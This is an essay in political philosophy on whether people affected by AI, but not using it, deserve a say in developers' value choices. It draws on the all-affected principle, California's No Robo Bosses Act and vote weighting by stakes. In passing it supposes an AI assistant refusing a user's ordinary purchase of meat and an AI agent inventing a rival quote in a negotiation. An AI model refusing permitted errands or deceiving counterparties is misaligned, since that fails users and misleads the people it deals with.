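Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg address this gap in a paper in Bowman's collection, using artificial agents as their test case. They argue that neither principle can settle who belongs to the demos without further claims about standing. These include claims about patiency, which means having interests that deserve political concern for one's own sake, and agency, which is the capacity for political action or judgement.

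The all-affected principle depends especially on patiency. A willow does better with water than without it, so in a thin sense it has interests, and a literal reading of the principle would include it. Most people will want to say that only some interests count, perhaps those of beings that can feel or have a sense of themselves. That may be right, but it is a moral claim that doesn't follow from the idea of being affected. If feeling is what matters, infants count, and trout probably do too.

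The all-subjected principle instead makes inclusion depend on agency. A law can bind only an entity that it recognises as having duties. On stricter readings, the entity must also be able to comply with the law or recognise its authority. New Zealand has made a river a legal person, which shows how far legal recognition alone can extend. The stricter readings exclude both rivers and babies, because neither can obey an order.

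The two requirements can conflict, most plainly for infants, whose interests matter as much as anyone's but who can't cast a vote or judge a policy. If affected people who can't act still have a claim, somebody else must exercise it for them. Gustaf Arrhenius proposes that "guardian angels" vote in the interests of future people. He also finds that, under this arrangement, some versions of the all-affected principle lead to total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of everyone's welfare. A rule about who gets a say would then become a theory of what to decide, and the guardians would need to know what is good for the people they represent, but not what those people think.

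## Whether the principle binds companies that set AI values

Dahl's version of the all-affected principle concerned governments. Companies decide how a chatbot should answer questions about a former colleague, and he neither elects them nor buys anything from them. An argument that people like him still have a claim to influence those decisions could run as follows:

1. The all-affected principle covers decisions by private organisations as well as by governments.
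2. Developers' value choices significantly affect people who do not use their systems.
3. The interests at stake are of a kind that gives people a claim to a say.
4. Existing law and politics do not already give affected non-users enough influence over these choices.
5. So developers owe affected non-users some influence over their value choices.

The influence could be as small as a proper review of the person's interests, so accepting the conclusion would not commit anyone to holding elections at OpenAI.

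Writers on AI disagree about whether an argument of this kind works. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *The Right to AI*, hold that every person and community affected by AI is entitled to shape, criticise and govern it. Laura Weidinger and Iason Gabriel, of the developer Google DeepMind, similarly say in Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* that everyone whom these technologies will affect should have a say in the principles that govern them. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, think the democratic case is promising in places but has several gaps.

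### Whether private decisions count

People who extend the principle beyond governments usually argue by analogy. Rubenstein sets out this analogy in her chapter on aid organisations, *International Non-Governmental Organizations, the All-Affected Principle, and Social Justice Organizations* (2024). The argument is that governments should include the people they significantly affect, and some private organisations also govern, so they should do the same. Some writers describe the work of humanitarian bodies as a form of governance. Other contributors to the collection apply the principle to charitable foundations and workplaces, and Archon Fung applies it to private corporations in general.

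The analogy to lawmaking fits some of a developer's decisions better than others. It hardly fits a decision to make the chatbot sound more cheerful, but OpenAI's rule on private information resembles a law in that it is general, it covers strangers, and customers cannot switch it off.

Mushkani and colleagues compare AI to infrastructure, which they say has a broad impact on society, plays an essential role in daily life and requires collective management. They say AI arguably meets all three criteria. The first two can be checked empirically, but whether AI requires collective management is the question in dispute, so it can't count as evidence.

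#### Ownership and free association

A defender of the developers can reply that a company owns its model and may decide what it writes, in line with Nozick's borrowed bus example. Similarly, a biographer decides what to write about a politician's former wife. The book may upset her for years, and she can sue if it libels her, but she has no right to help edit the chapter on her marriage.

Freedom of association supports a similar reply. People may found a newspaper, a church or a club around values that others dislike. Steingrüber and Baum imagine a bowling club that bans men from wearing skirts and women from wearing trousers. They think the club does not coerce its members as long as members can easily bowl elsewhere.

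This is a good defence of rules for people who have joined, but the colleague hasn't joined anything. Ownership has a similar limit. A tannery's owner may run it as he likes in many respects, but that doesn't make him the owner of the river it drains into. Both rights explain why the company gets to decide first, but they don't show that outsiders have no claims against the decision.

The example of the biographer is harder to dismiss, because she also affects outsiders. But she makes one judgement about one woman, whom she has presumably thought about, while a developer's rule produces text about an unlimited number of people whom nobody at the company has considered. A newspaper's policy on naming private individuals is a closer comparison. Most people would think those individuals should be able to demand a correction and complain to somebody independent, but few would give them a place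 in the editorial meeting. If the comparison holds, it supports giving affected outsiders some influence over private decisions and counts against giving them anything like a vote.

#### Inclusion as a way of entrenching power

Rubenstein has a different worry about the analogy with government. Critics who ask aid organisations to govern more inclusively assume that these organisations should be governing. Oxfam might consult villagers well and thereby make it less likely that the villagers' own government ever takes over. A developer that set up a panel of non-users could likewise strengthen its position as the body that makes the rules. Abiri made much the same complaint about Meta's Oversight Board.

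Her point about the principle's "exclusive face", which denies a say to people without a stake, applies to developers too. She takes "affected" to refer to basic interests, so a rich American company cannot claim a say over Mexican environmental policy just because the policy slightly lowers its profits. By the same test, a developer's claim to decide how models treat private individuals looks rather weak, since that decision affects its revenue but probably none of its staff's basic interests.

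A developer can't simply withdraw from decisions about AI values. Rubenstein describes a dilemma for aid organisations, which can hardly help with a problem without gaining influence over it. A company that releases a chatbot finds influence even harder to avoid, because the chatbot will respond somehow when a user asks about a colleague, and even a policy of always refusing is a value choice. The company could leave that choice to a legislature or an independent body, if one were willing to make it. Until then, the company has influence whether or not it has a right to it, which is probably the best reason for applying the principle to developers.

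### Risks, interests and reasons for a say

A developer's value choices matter a great deal to people whom a chatbot describes and very little to workers whom cheap software replaces. But most private people will never be the subject of a damaging profile. A permissive rule exposes nearly everyone to a small risk and seriously harms a few people, whom nobody can identify in advance. If only those few count as affected, the developer can't consult them before it makes the rule. If everyone at risk counts, the second premise is true of nearly the whole public. The premise is then easier to defend, but critics can reply that the public already has governments to act for it.

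The risk from screening falls mainly on people who apply to employers that have turned the tool on, and those employers have the applicants' names and email addresses.

An applicant's interest in earning a living would meet any of the usual thresholds, including Warren's essential interests and Gould's human rights. So would a man's interest in his reputation if a chatbot falsely accused him of a crime, though not if it only called him dull.

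It is harder to show that people with a serious interest in a decision should have a say in it, because protecting them might be enough. In the case of Grok's sexualised images, giving the people in the photographs a say would have added little, because a firm refusal would have protected them and nobody needed to consult them to know that they would mind.

The frank profile and the gap in a CV are different because reasonable people disagree about what fair treatment would be. Steingrüber and Baum explain that this disagreement matters because a developer that doesn't know for certain which rule is right can't justify its rule by showing that it is correct. Democratic approaches try to supply a political justification instead, by giving everyone affected a say.

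They add that giving people a say may not be the only substitute. A developer could weight each moral theory by how likely it is to be true, score the possible rules under each theory, and choose the rule with the highest weighted total. But somebody has to set the weights, and people who disagree about privacy will probably disagree about the weights too.

#### Justification or a say

In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling begin with what developers owe to the people their AI systems affect. They criticise two familiar aims for AI: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They object that neither takes seriously the need to justify to the people affected how AI systems operate. They want developers to align AI with principles that come out of fair processes. In a passage that Steingrüber and Baum quote, Gabriel and Keeling warn that aligning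 AI with a given moral scheme could lead to "unjust value imposition or even domination".

The demand that a rule be justified to everyone it affects is close to Weidinger and Gabriel's view that everyone affected should have a say. But a developer can justify a rule to someone it has never met, by finding reasons she could accept, without giving her a say.

Weidinger, Gabriel and their colleagues ran five studies with 2,508 participants, based on John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. Nautilus reports that participants who did not know whether they would be advantaged or disadvantaged were more likely to choose principles for AI that favoured the worst off. Someone who did not know whether she would request a profile or be its subject might also give the colleague's interests their due, although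 the studies varied people's advantages and not their use of AI. Even then, nobody would have consulted the colleague. Weidinger and Gabriel do not suggest that such experiments can settle the principles alone, and say that this requires democratically legitimate avenues.

People may also care about having a say even when it changes nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, describe an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods. Participants did not find the division fairer when the algorithm was explained to them, but they did when they could discuss and change the division, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman take this as support for giving people a voice, but they concede that participants may only have concluded that no better division was available. The participants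 also knew that a division was taking place, whereas the colleague does not know that he has a profile.

### Affected, subjected or both

The argument would be stronger if it also held under the rival principle, which gives a say only to people whom an authority binds or coerces. Steingrüber and Baum distinguish authority, which gives people reasons to act by issuing commands or making claims on them, from coercive power, which restricts their freedom to act as they wish. They think AI more often raises concerns about coercive power. For example, an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat makes meat harder for its user to get, without commanding the user to become a vegetarian.

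Whether an AI assistant coerces a user by refusing to buy meat for her depends on her alternatives. If she can buy the meat herself or switch to another assistant, she is no more coerced than someone whose local supermarket sells only vegan food. One proposal is therefore to make sure that several AI systems with different values are available for every purpose.

Their definition of democratic approaches mentions everyone affected, directly or indirectly, but their discussion of coercion is about users. Its remedy, a wider choice of chatbots, could hurt other people. Suppose four chatbots refuse to write a frank profile of the colleague and a fifth agrees. A user who wants the profile will use the fifth. The colleague has no subscription to cancel, and the more chatbots users can choose from, the more likely it is that one will write about him.

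A screened applicant has a better claim to count as subjected. An employer may tell her to complete an assessment, and she loses her chance of the job if she refuses. That is something like a command with a penalty, although she has no right to the job and can apply elsewhere. Her position gets worse if most employers in her trade use the same tool and it marks her down each time for the same gap in her work history. The common screening logic alleged in *Mobley* would, if proved, come closer to this situation. Even then, the developer would have power over her mostly through the employers, who impose the assessment and could drop it.

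A chatbot that falsely describes a man as a criminal does not order him to do anything, and he is as free as before to work and travel until other people believe the description. He therefore probably has no claim to a say under the all-subjected principle, even though his treatment depends more directly on the developer's values than the applicant's does. The principle would favour the applicant, whose complaint is largely about employers, and exclude the man, whose complaint is about the developer.

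An argument from domination covers more of these cases. Wielinga and Buijsman draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that people live under domination if others can determine the conditions of their action without reciprocation. They apply this to AI in recruitment and credit scoring. Young's definition also includes control through the structural consequences of what others do, so it could cover a man whose neighbours and bank all rely on the same false profile. It covers him less well if only one acquaintance reads the profile and doesn't care about it. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that how severe the influence must be is somewhat open.

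### Whether elected governments are the proper channel

Himmelreich's objections bear mainly on the fourth premise. He argues, for instance, that AI does not need democratic legitimation of its own. According to Wielinga and Buijsman, he holds that institutions need it if, for instance, they coerce people or have a pervasive impact on their lives. In his view, AI never has that impact by itself, because it always operates inside an institution that already had the power. An employer could turn people away long before it bought scoring software. If its decisions need more democratic control, the law should control the employer.

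Wielinga and Buijsman argue that social media networks and search engines depend on their algorithms for their reach, so their impact can't be attributed to an older institution. A chatbot that profiles strangers is more like a search engine than an employer. Private detectives have long sold such profiles, but they charge a fee and write them one at a time.

Himmelreich also argues that wider participation would be redundant because it would overlap with existing forms of governance, and that it would lead to injustice because of the resources it requires. The people with most at stake often have the least time and money for meetings, so a participatory process could give more power to people who already have plenty. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants, which would help those who hear about the process and can take part.

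Someone persuaded by these objections can hold that affected people should have influence through elected governments. A legislature can bind every developer at once, and voters can remove its members. A company that consults the public chooses whom to consult and may ignore what they say. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) replies to sceptics in general and lists eight of their arguments as misconceptions. But the argument for relying on elected governments is clearly a serious one, and a recent California law shows what such governments can achieve.

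#### California's ban on firing by software alone

On 30 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". From 1 July 2027, employers in the state may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026), if an employer relies primarily on such a system, a human must corroborate the decision using either the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, the employer may not use it. The employee must receive written notice and can ask for a description of her data that the system used.

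Workers influenced this bill through the state's federation of labour unions, which represents 2.3 million members and sponsored it (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill passed the Senate by 28 votes to 10 and the Assembly by 53 to 14. An employee whose manager uses software on her is an affected non-user, so ordinary politics gave at least some affected non-users what they had asked for.

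The new act does not cover hiring or independent contractors, though a broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, 2026). The act therefore does not protect an applicant such as Mobley, but other laws against discrimination still do. One possible reason for leaving applicants out is that employees have unions to lobby for them and job applicants, as a group, do not. Enforcement is also fairly modest, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation and no standalone right for workers to sue.

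The act mostly does not regulate the software's values. It forbids using a system to infer someone's protected status or to punish them for exercising legal rights, but it does not specify how a productivity score should treat, for example, a slow week after a bereavement. The legislature can go further. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists another new requirement, that developers of clinical decision tools take reasonable steps to reduce known or predictable bias. It also lists stronger protection against deepfakes and false impersonation, which helps people whom AI depicts.

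So it would be wrong to say that politics gives affected non-users no influence over value choices. In California it gives them some, unevenly.

#### People outside the jurisdiction

The act binds employers in California, so a warehouse worker in Nevada whose manager uses the same Californian software gets no human reviewer under it. She couldn't vote for the legislators who passed it, and she would have no say if a future Californian law made the software worse for her. She is in much the same position as Downton's farmers.

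Her own state could pass a similar law, as several other states already restrict automated employment decisions. That would resolve most of her complaint, because the state can regulate her employer. Local laws work less well for people whom a chatbot describes. If a user in Texas asks a chatbot made in San Francisco about a private individual in Ghana, the harm may occur in Ghana while the user, the company and its computers are all elsewhere. Ghana can legislate, but a company that earns little there has less reason to change its model than if California or the European Union objected.

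A stricter rule in one place, such as California, would sometimes protect people elsewhere, since a developer may find it easier to train one model for everybody. But those people would have no influence over the rule, and would lose its protection if Californians changed their minds.

The argument faces a more awkward problem at the national level. According to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* (2026), Newsom blamed President Trump for the lack of comprehensive federal regulation, a day after Trump said that leading technology companies had signed a voluntary accord to "self-police" AI development. A defender of the developers can argue that Americans elected a government that decided to leave these matters largely to companies, so it would be undemocratic for a panel of affected people to overrule that decision.

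This has some weight for American voters. But leaving a choice to a company does not settle how the company should make it. A president who lets developers regulate themselves has not told them to ignore the colleague, and they could consult people like him without overruling anyone. Americans also can't waive the claims of the person in Ghana. The fourth premise is therefore weakest for citizens of a state that has considered and legislated on a particular value choice, and strongest for foreigners and people affected by choices that no legislature has examined.

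### What developers owe and what deployers owe

Even if the premises hold, they do not make developers responsible for everything people do with their models. Wielinga and Buijsman want affected people to have control in return over "the developer or deployer's actions", which leaves open whether that means the developer or the deployer. A sensible way to divide responsibility is to ask whose choice would have changed the effect.

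For screened applicants and employees, the deployer is often the employer. The employer decides whether to ask for a score and whether a person reviews it, and it has the applicant's address, so it can tell her about the score. It is therefore the natural party to owe her notice and a chance to object. California's act also assigns these duties to the employer for dismissals. A collective agreement can waive the act's requirements if it does so explicitly, covers pay and conditions, and protects against algorithmic discrimination. Unionised workers can therefore negotiate their own terms with the employer, which gives them more influence than most consultations do.

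However, an employer can only review what it knows about. The act entitles an employee to a description of her data, so she may learn that the system counted her absences but not how heavily. If the developer set that weight, the employer may not know it either. The developer then also has a duty to provide at least enough information for the employer's reviewer to do more than accept the screening result. Before selling the tool, it should also consider how the weight affects people with long illnesses, because an applicant can't raise the problem with an employer that doesn't know about the weight.

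The researchers on r/changemyview chose the concealment, so they, rather than the developer, owed the forum's members a chance to refuse. In the case of the colleague's profile, however, the user is the only person who might count as a deployer, and it would be odd to require her to consult the colleague before she asks a question. If anyone owes him influence over the general rule, it is the company that wrote it.

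Affected non-users have a stronger claim to a say in a developer's decisions than in a single user's, largely because the developer's decisions affect far more people. A homeowner who uses an AI agent to negotiate with a plumber should not have it invent a rival quote, but she doesn't need to give plumbers a say in how she bargains. A developer that decides whether every such agent may invent quotes is setting terms for much of the trade, so plumbers have a far better case for being consulted.

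## Whether a right to a say requires counting attitudes

Suppose a developer agrees that it owes job applicants some influence over how its screening software treats gaps in their work history. It could hire a doctor to explain why people who have been ill have such gaps, and change the software accordingly, without learning what any applicant thinks. Or it could survey 10,000 applicants, publish their answers and leave the software unchanged. The survey would do less for applicants even though it would reveal far more about what they think.

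### Five things a say could mean

Consider one applicant who was out of work for two years because of an illness. The developer could give her a say in at least five ways:

- It could review her interests, by having someone work out how the rule affects people like her and take this into account. Nobody needs to contact her.
- It could count her attitude, by asking whether she accepts the rule and adding her answer to a total. Anthropic did something close to this when it gathered principles from a thousand people for a "collective constitution", an experiment that *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes.
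- It could hear her, by letting her explain what is wrong with the rule to people who have to listen before they decide.
- It could give her a vote.
- It could give her a veto, so that the rule could not go ahead without her agreement.

These don't form a simple scale from weak to strong. Her answer to a survey is one of 10,000, but at a hearing she might raise something that nobody at the developer had thought of and change the rule single-handedly. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) see nothing unfair in this extra influence, because it works by persuading other people with reasons, but they object to influence gained through fame, threats or bribes. However, a survey could show how many other applicants agree with her, which a hearing would not.

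A veto would give this applicant too much power, since the rule also affects employers and other applicants, and she would be deciding for all of them. Vetoes suit matters that concern one person almost exclusively, such as Brighouse and Fleurbaey's examples of a person's thoughts, movements and physical integrity. The people in the photographs that Grok's users altered have a good claim to something like a veto over sexualised pictures of themselves.

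### Influence and belief

Unlike sociological legitimacy, which concerns people's beliefs, the all-affected principle concerns their influence. A survey gives people influence if different answers could have led to a different decision. For example, a developer might survey applicants about a rule and promise to drop it if most reject it. The applicants then have influence even if most accept the rule and it stays. They have none if the developer would keep the rule whatever they answered.

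A survey that could not have changed anything also does nothing for the values behind the principle. It doesn't protect applicants' interests, because the developer does not act on what it learns. It doesn't help them govern their own lives, and it places no new check on the developer's power over them. Abiri warns that companies may hold "ceremonies of consultation without voice", which he considers a form of legitimacy-washing. But even such a survey can be good evidence of what applicants believe. It may be better evidence than a binding survey, since people who know that their answers will decide the matter have a reason to exaggerate.

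People can also come to see an authority as legitimate without gaining influence over it. Abiri cites research by Fu, Xu and Zhang on respondents in China, who saw policies as more legitimate when they had a legal form, even without guaranteed rights or independent courts. This held even for censorship of online speech. Signs of fair procedure, such as voice and respectful treatment, had a larger effect than legal form. Conversely, people can have influence over a decision without accepting the authority behind it. An applicant might vote on the screening rule, lose, and still reject both the rule and the company's authority because she believes a software company has no business judging her illness.

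### The missing premise

To get from the all-affected principle to a duty to count attitudes, someone would have to argue roughly as follows:

1. Affected non-users should be able to influence a developer's value choices.
2. They can't have the influence they are owed unless the developer finds out their attitudes and gives them weight.
3. So the developer must find out their attitudes and give them weight.

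The second premise does not follow from the all-affected principle itself. Fung and Gray count a legal duty to review people's interests as a form of influence, and a developer could carry out such a review without asking anyone's opinion. If the premise is true, its support has to come from the reasons for accepting the principle.

Protecting people's interests is a reason to count their attitudes only in some cases. Nobody needs to ask a man whether a false accusation would harm him. But suppose the developer could either make the software ignore gaps or add a box in which applicants explain them. The applicant would have to disclose her illness to use the box, so which option is better for her depends partly on how much she values her privacy. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that we often know roughly how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option they prefer, and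 that a vote can then reveal their preferences. A dozen interviews might be enough if the applicants all said the same thing, but if they disagreed, the developer would have reason to count how many preferred each option.

Self-determination supports the premise more directly, because it requires that people's judgement should matter as well as their welfare. Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich make a similar point about philanthropy in a chapter that Fung and Gray summarise. The Gates Foundation contributed to AIDS treatment and care in Botswana, where deaths from AIDS fell significantly after about $100 million of support. Infant mortality rose over the same period, and maternal mortality rose sharply. Some critics think the better-paid AIDS work drew doctors and nurses away from primary care. Saunders-Hastings and Reich argue that donors should include the people they help in deciding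 which interests to advance, even when a donation does no harm.

If they are right, a review of applicants' interests by experts isn't enough. But counting attitudes may not be enough either. An applicant exercises little control over her life by ticking "somewhat acceptable" on a form that the developer wrote. She would have more control if she could also propose a different rule. With thousands of applicants, however, some sort of count is probably the only way to give each person's judgement any weight.

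Non-domination does not support the premise. The applicant needs a check on the developer's power, and an independent regulator that could overturn the rule would provide one even if nobody knew how many applicants accepted the rule. If a developer surveyed applicants every year and followed the results, but remained free to stop whenever it liked, its power over them would still be unchecked.

So a right to a say does not always include a right to have one's attitude counted. A developer that claims public acceptance needs to know people's attitudes because the claim is about attitudes, and this would be true even if it owed applicants no say. If it protected applicants very well without asking what they thought, it might have met its obligations to them, but it could not claim that they accepted its rule.

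### Whose beliefs count

A developer measuring sociological legitimacy has to decide whose beliefs to measure. Abiri's definition refers to beliefs "among those subject to power". His examples include search engines, which shape what people can find out, so the phrase covers more than people who receive orders. On this reading, the screened applicant is subject to the developer's power. The former colleague probably is too, because the developer's rules affect what other people learn about him.

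Political scientists who study international organisations draw the line differently. In *Whose legitimacy beliefs count?*, Bexell, Jönsson and Stappert (2021) use Jonas Tallberg and Michael Zürn's distinction between constituencies, which have institutional political bonds with an authority, and observers, which do not. The World Health Organization's member states and their citizens, for example, are constituencies. Bexell and colleagues add, citing Bexell and Jönsson's *Audiences of De(Legitimation) in Global Governance* (2018), that the line is less clear for private bodies.

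It is unclear who an AI developer's constituents are. Users have a contract with the company, but no political bond in the usual sense. If we treated the contract as such a bond, users would be the constituency, and the colleague would be an observer, like a retired teacher who merely has opinions about chatbots. That would put him in the wrong group, because the company's rules can damage his reputation but not hers.

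Bexell and colleagues mainly study which groups an institution tries to convince of its legitimacy. They argue that choosing these audiences is an exercise of power because it raises the status of some people's beliefs over others'. They examined documents and conducted 12 interviews with staff at the World Health Organization, the International Criminal Court and the Forest Stewardship Council, a private body that certifies forest products. Someone at the Forest Stewardship Council told them that members come first and certificate holders next, "and then we try to squeeze in consumers where we can".

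Institutions may also favour outsiders who have money or status. The World Health Organization addresses philanthropic foundations, which provide a growing part of its funding. Bexell and colleagues also cite Jan Aart Scholte's finding that the International Monetary Fund's contacts with civil society in sub-Saharan Africa leaned towards urban, professional, propertied men in culturally Western circles. But staff at the International Criminal Court named communities affected by the crimes under investigation as an important audience.

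A developer that surveys only its users is also choosing an audience. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that it makes no sense to call an AI system aligned without specifying for whom. He separates the people a system acts for, such as users and companies, from the people it affects. He notes that in predictive policing, the communities most affected are the least able to correct the model.

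Whose beliefs count toward sociological legitimacy depends on what the developer claims. If it claims that the public accepts its privacy rule, the retired teacher's view counts as much as anyone's. If it claims that the people who have to live with the rule accept it, the views that count are those of everyone the rule significantly affects, both users and non-users. Observers' beliefs still matter in practice because observers vote and sit on juries, but they can't accept a rule on the colleague's behalf.

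### Five difficult people

Angell and Huseby assume that any reasonable version of the all-affected principle needs a moral filter to exclude offensive interests, such as an interest in harming others. This filter should exclude particular interests rather than the people who hold them. Suppose a bank uses AI to flag suspicious payments, and a fraudster objects. The filter would exclude his interest in keeping other people's money, but not his interest in being able to challenge the bank if it blocks his wages by mistake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey similarly hold that criminals may forfeit some rights but keep their stakes in many political decisions.

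It would also be hard to exclude fraudsters from a survey, because honest customers whose payments the bank has wrongly blocked will object too. If the bank dismissed objectors as probable fraudsters, it would lose the answers it most needs.

The fraudster may not even reject the bank's authority. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, quotes the legal scholar Richard Fallon, who defines legitimacy as an active belief, "whether warranted or not", that claims to authority deserve respect or obedience for reasons beyond self-interest. A fraudster can think banks are right to check payments and still hope that they miss his. A survey should therefore measure whether people think the checks are right, and not just whether they like them.

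The case is different for a politician who wants a chatbot to stop telling voters that she missed half of last year's parliamentary votes. The statement is true, and it may end her career. No moral filter would exclude her, because wanting a good reputation is not offensive. She should be able to explain that she was in hospital, and the chatbot's answer would be better if it included this. But voters need the information to judge her, so she should not have a veto. Even if a survey accurately found that most politicians rejected candid answers about their records, that would be a poor reason to change the rule.

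The former colleague doesn't know about his profile, so he has no attitude towards it. He might still have a view about the general rule if someone explained it to him. Abiri argues that people can't form the beliefs on which legitimacy rests if they can't see how a system is governed. It would therefore be wrong to record the colleague as either accepting or rejecting the rule. Suppose that of 100 affected people, 30 accept a rule, 10 reject it and 60 have never heard of it. A developer could truthfully report that 75% of those with a view accept the rule, but only 30% of all affected people do. The colleague's lack of an attitude doesn't reduce the duty to review his interests, since he can lose a job over the profile without learning that it exists.

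Resignation is harder to detect. Suppose a 58-year-old applicant, after several hundred rejections, tells an interviewer that she can live with the way software scores her. She may only mean that she has stopped fighting it. If so, she doesn't accept the rule, because finding something tolerable has to mean more than being able to survive it. The interviewer could find out by asking which rule she would choose.

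But she may have come to believe that people with gaps in their work history deserve lower scores. In that case she does accept the rule, and a survey of sociological legitimacy has to record this, whether or not her belief is warranted. Brighouse and Fleurbaey call such adaptive preferences "particularly difficult", citing women who support decisions that confirm their own domination, and do not resolve the problem. If years of being marked down led her to accept the rule, her acceptance seems to give it little moral support.

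Finally, a school might use software that flags an eight-year-old as needing extra help. His stake is as large as an adult's would be, and possibly larger, since the label may follow him for years. Brighouse and Fleurbaey hold that everyone's interests deserve effective representation in proportion to their stakes. They think people who can't fully represent themselves should have power in proportion to their competence, and a trustee should exercise the rest. They accept age as a rough measure of a child's competence, partly because an age limit doesn't stigmatise anyone.

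But a survey of parents would not reveal the boy's attitude. His parents may object because the flag embarrasses them, even though he likes the extra lessons. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think parents are well placed to judge a child's short-term interests but have no special insight into the child's long-term political interests. The school can give the boy's interests full weight, but he may have no reliable attitude for it to count. At fifteen, he could tell the school a lot about what living with the label is like.

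### Influence in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. They define a stake as the difference the available options make to someone's interests, and they understand interests in terms of a flourishing life, not just money. Strong feelings alone don't entitle anyone to more power. For example, someone who is furious about a chatbot's cheerful tone still has only a small stake in it.

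They regard equal votes as the special case in which stakes are roughly equal, as they may be in a national election. Angell and Huseby illustrate the problem with equal votes when stakes differ. Three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to a different person, who supports it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one, so everybody loses the vote that matters most to them. If votes are proportional to stakes, all three proposals pass.

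Weighting can also change the result for an AI system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a screening rule affects 900 users, such as recruiters, with a stake of 1 each, and 100 applicants with a stake of 12 each. Suppose also that 80% of the users and 20% of the applicants accept the rule.

| | People | People who accept | Total stake | Stake of those who accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
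| Users | 900 | 720 | 900 | 720 |
| Screened applicants | 100 | 20 | 1,200 | 240 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 740 (74%) | 2,100 | 960 (46%) |

Almost three-quarters of people accept the rule when everyone counts equally, but support falls just short of a majority when people are weighted by their stakes. The coverage gap doesn't contribute to this difference, since the count includes everyone.

The unweighted figure is the share of affected people who accept the rule (74%), and the weighted figure is the share of everything at stake that belongs to those people (46%). Both are correct, but the weighted figure matters more if the question is who should prevail. Brighouse and Fleurbaey wrote about distributing power, so applying their weights to survey answers extends their proposal.

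Their main formal argument for weighted voting is a theorem about choices between two options. Each person's vote is weighted by the difference the choice makes to her interests, after a transformation that can give priority to people who are badly off. If everyone votes in their own interests, the votes for an option add up to what its supporters would gain, and the votes against it add up to what its opponents would lose. The option with the higher total of transformed interests therefore always wins.

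One simple transformation of this kind is to take the square root of each person's welfare. Someone who goes from 4 to 9 then gets a weight of 1, because the square root rises from 2 to 3. Someone who goes from 100 to 105 also gains five units but gets a weight of only about 0.25.

The theorem depends on people voting in their own interests, but people can accept a rule that goes against theirs. The 20 applicants who accept the rule may do so because they think it is fair, even though they lose interviews under it. The 46% therefore doesn't measure whether the rule does more good than harm.

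### Who may set the weights

The result depends heavily on the assumption that an applicant's stake is 12 times a user's. If it were 5 times, weighted acceptance would be about 59%. Above 9 times, there would no longer be a majority for acceptance.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would take the weights from a theory of social justice. They argue that if stakes were defined in any other way, giving people power in proportion to their stakes would sometimes work against justice. Angell and Huseby object that people disagree about justice and should decide such disagreements together, and that building one theory into the weights settles the matter before anyone votes. Angell and Huseby would weight votes only by how much a decision affects each person, including how important the affected interests are to her.

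This avoids relying on a full theory of justice, but someone still has to judge how a lost interview compares with an hour of a recruiter's time. The affected people could vote on the weights, but they would need weights for that vote too. Measuring stakes can also be intrusive, as Angell and Huseby acknowledge. To give the applicant who was ill the right weight, the developer might have to learn about her illness, which she may want to keep private.

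The developer is a poor choice to set the weights, because it earns money from the users and could get the answer it wanted by choosing a ratio of 8. An independent body would be better, though people would still dispute its figures. Often nobody needs an exact figure. Here people only need to decide whether the rule matters more than nine times as much to an applicant as to a recruiter, and they may agree on that even if they could never agree on a precise ratio. If they can't, the developer should report that the majority depends on the answer.

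Some weighting happens without anyone planning it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that a minority with high stakes can win an ordinary vote if enough of the majority don't vote. In the example, if all 100 applicants voted but only 100 typical users did, the vote would be tied at 100 each. But turnout also depends on who hears about a vote and has time for it. Markets tend to have the opposite effect. Fung and Gray cite Karl Marx's observation that the party with more at stake in a bargain typically has less power. A poor worker, for example, probably needs the job more than the employer needs that worker.

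### Whether to add up serious complaints

Even with well-chosen weights, enough users can outweigh the applicants. Suppose the screening tool becomes popular and the 900 users become 9,000, while everything else stays the same. Weighted acceptance rises from 46% to 73%, although the 80 of 100 applicants who rejected the rule still have the same complaint. Giving priority to the worst off only raises the number of users needed for this result. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's formula allows any degree of priority as long as it is finite, so enough small benefits can always outweigh a serious loss.

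*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) argues that when developers combine many people's preferences into a single reward model, which scores a model's possible responses during training, they distribute the benefits unfairly and risk erasing minority perspectives. A single acceptance figure can similarly hide a minority. A developer could avoid this by reporting separately that 80% of users and 20% of applicants accept the rule.

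Another approach is to compare complaints one at a time. An applicant loses more if software keeps rejecting her because she was once ill than any recruiter loses from a slower shortlist. On this view, the number of recruiters doesn't matter, and the developer should change the rule if doing so gives no one else an equally serious complaint.

This seems right for wrongs such as discrimination, where a majority's approval is no defence, but it is too strict as a general method. Any screening rule will badly disappoint someone. And if two rules cause equally serious harm, one to 10 applicants and the other to 1,000, the numbers surely matter. The politician's complaint was serious too, but it did not justify hiding her voting record. Someone therefore has to investigate whether a serious complaint is justified, because counting attitudes can't show this. The 80 applicants who reject the rule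 may be mistaken about what the software does, but if they are right that it penalises them for having been ill, the developer can't answer them by pointing to the 720 users who are content with it.

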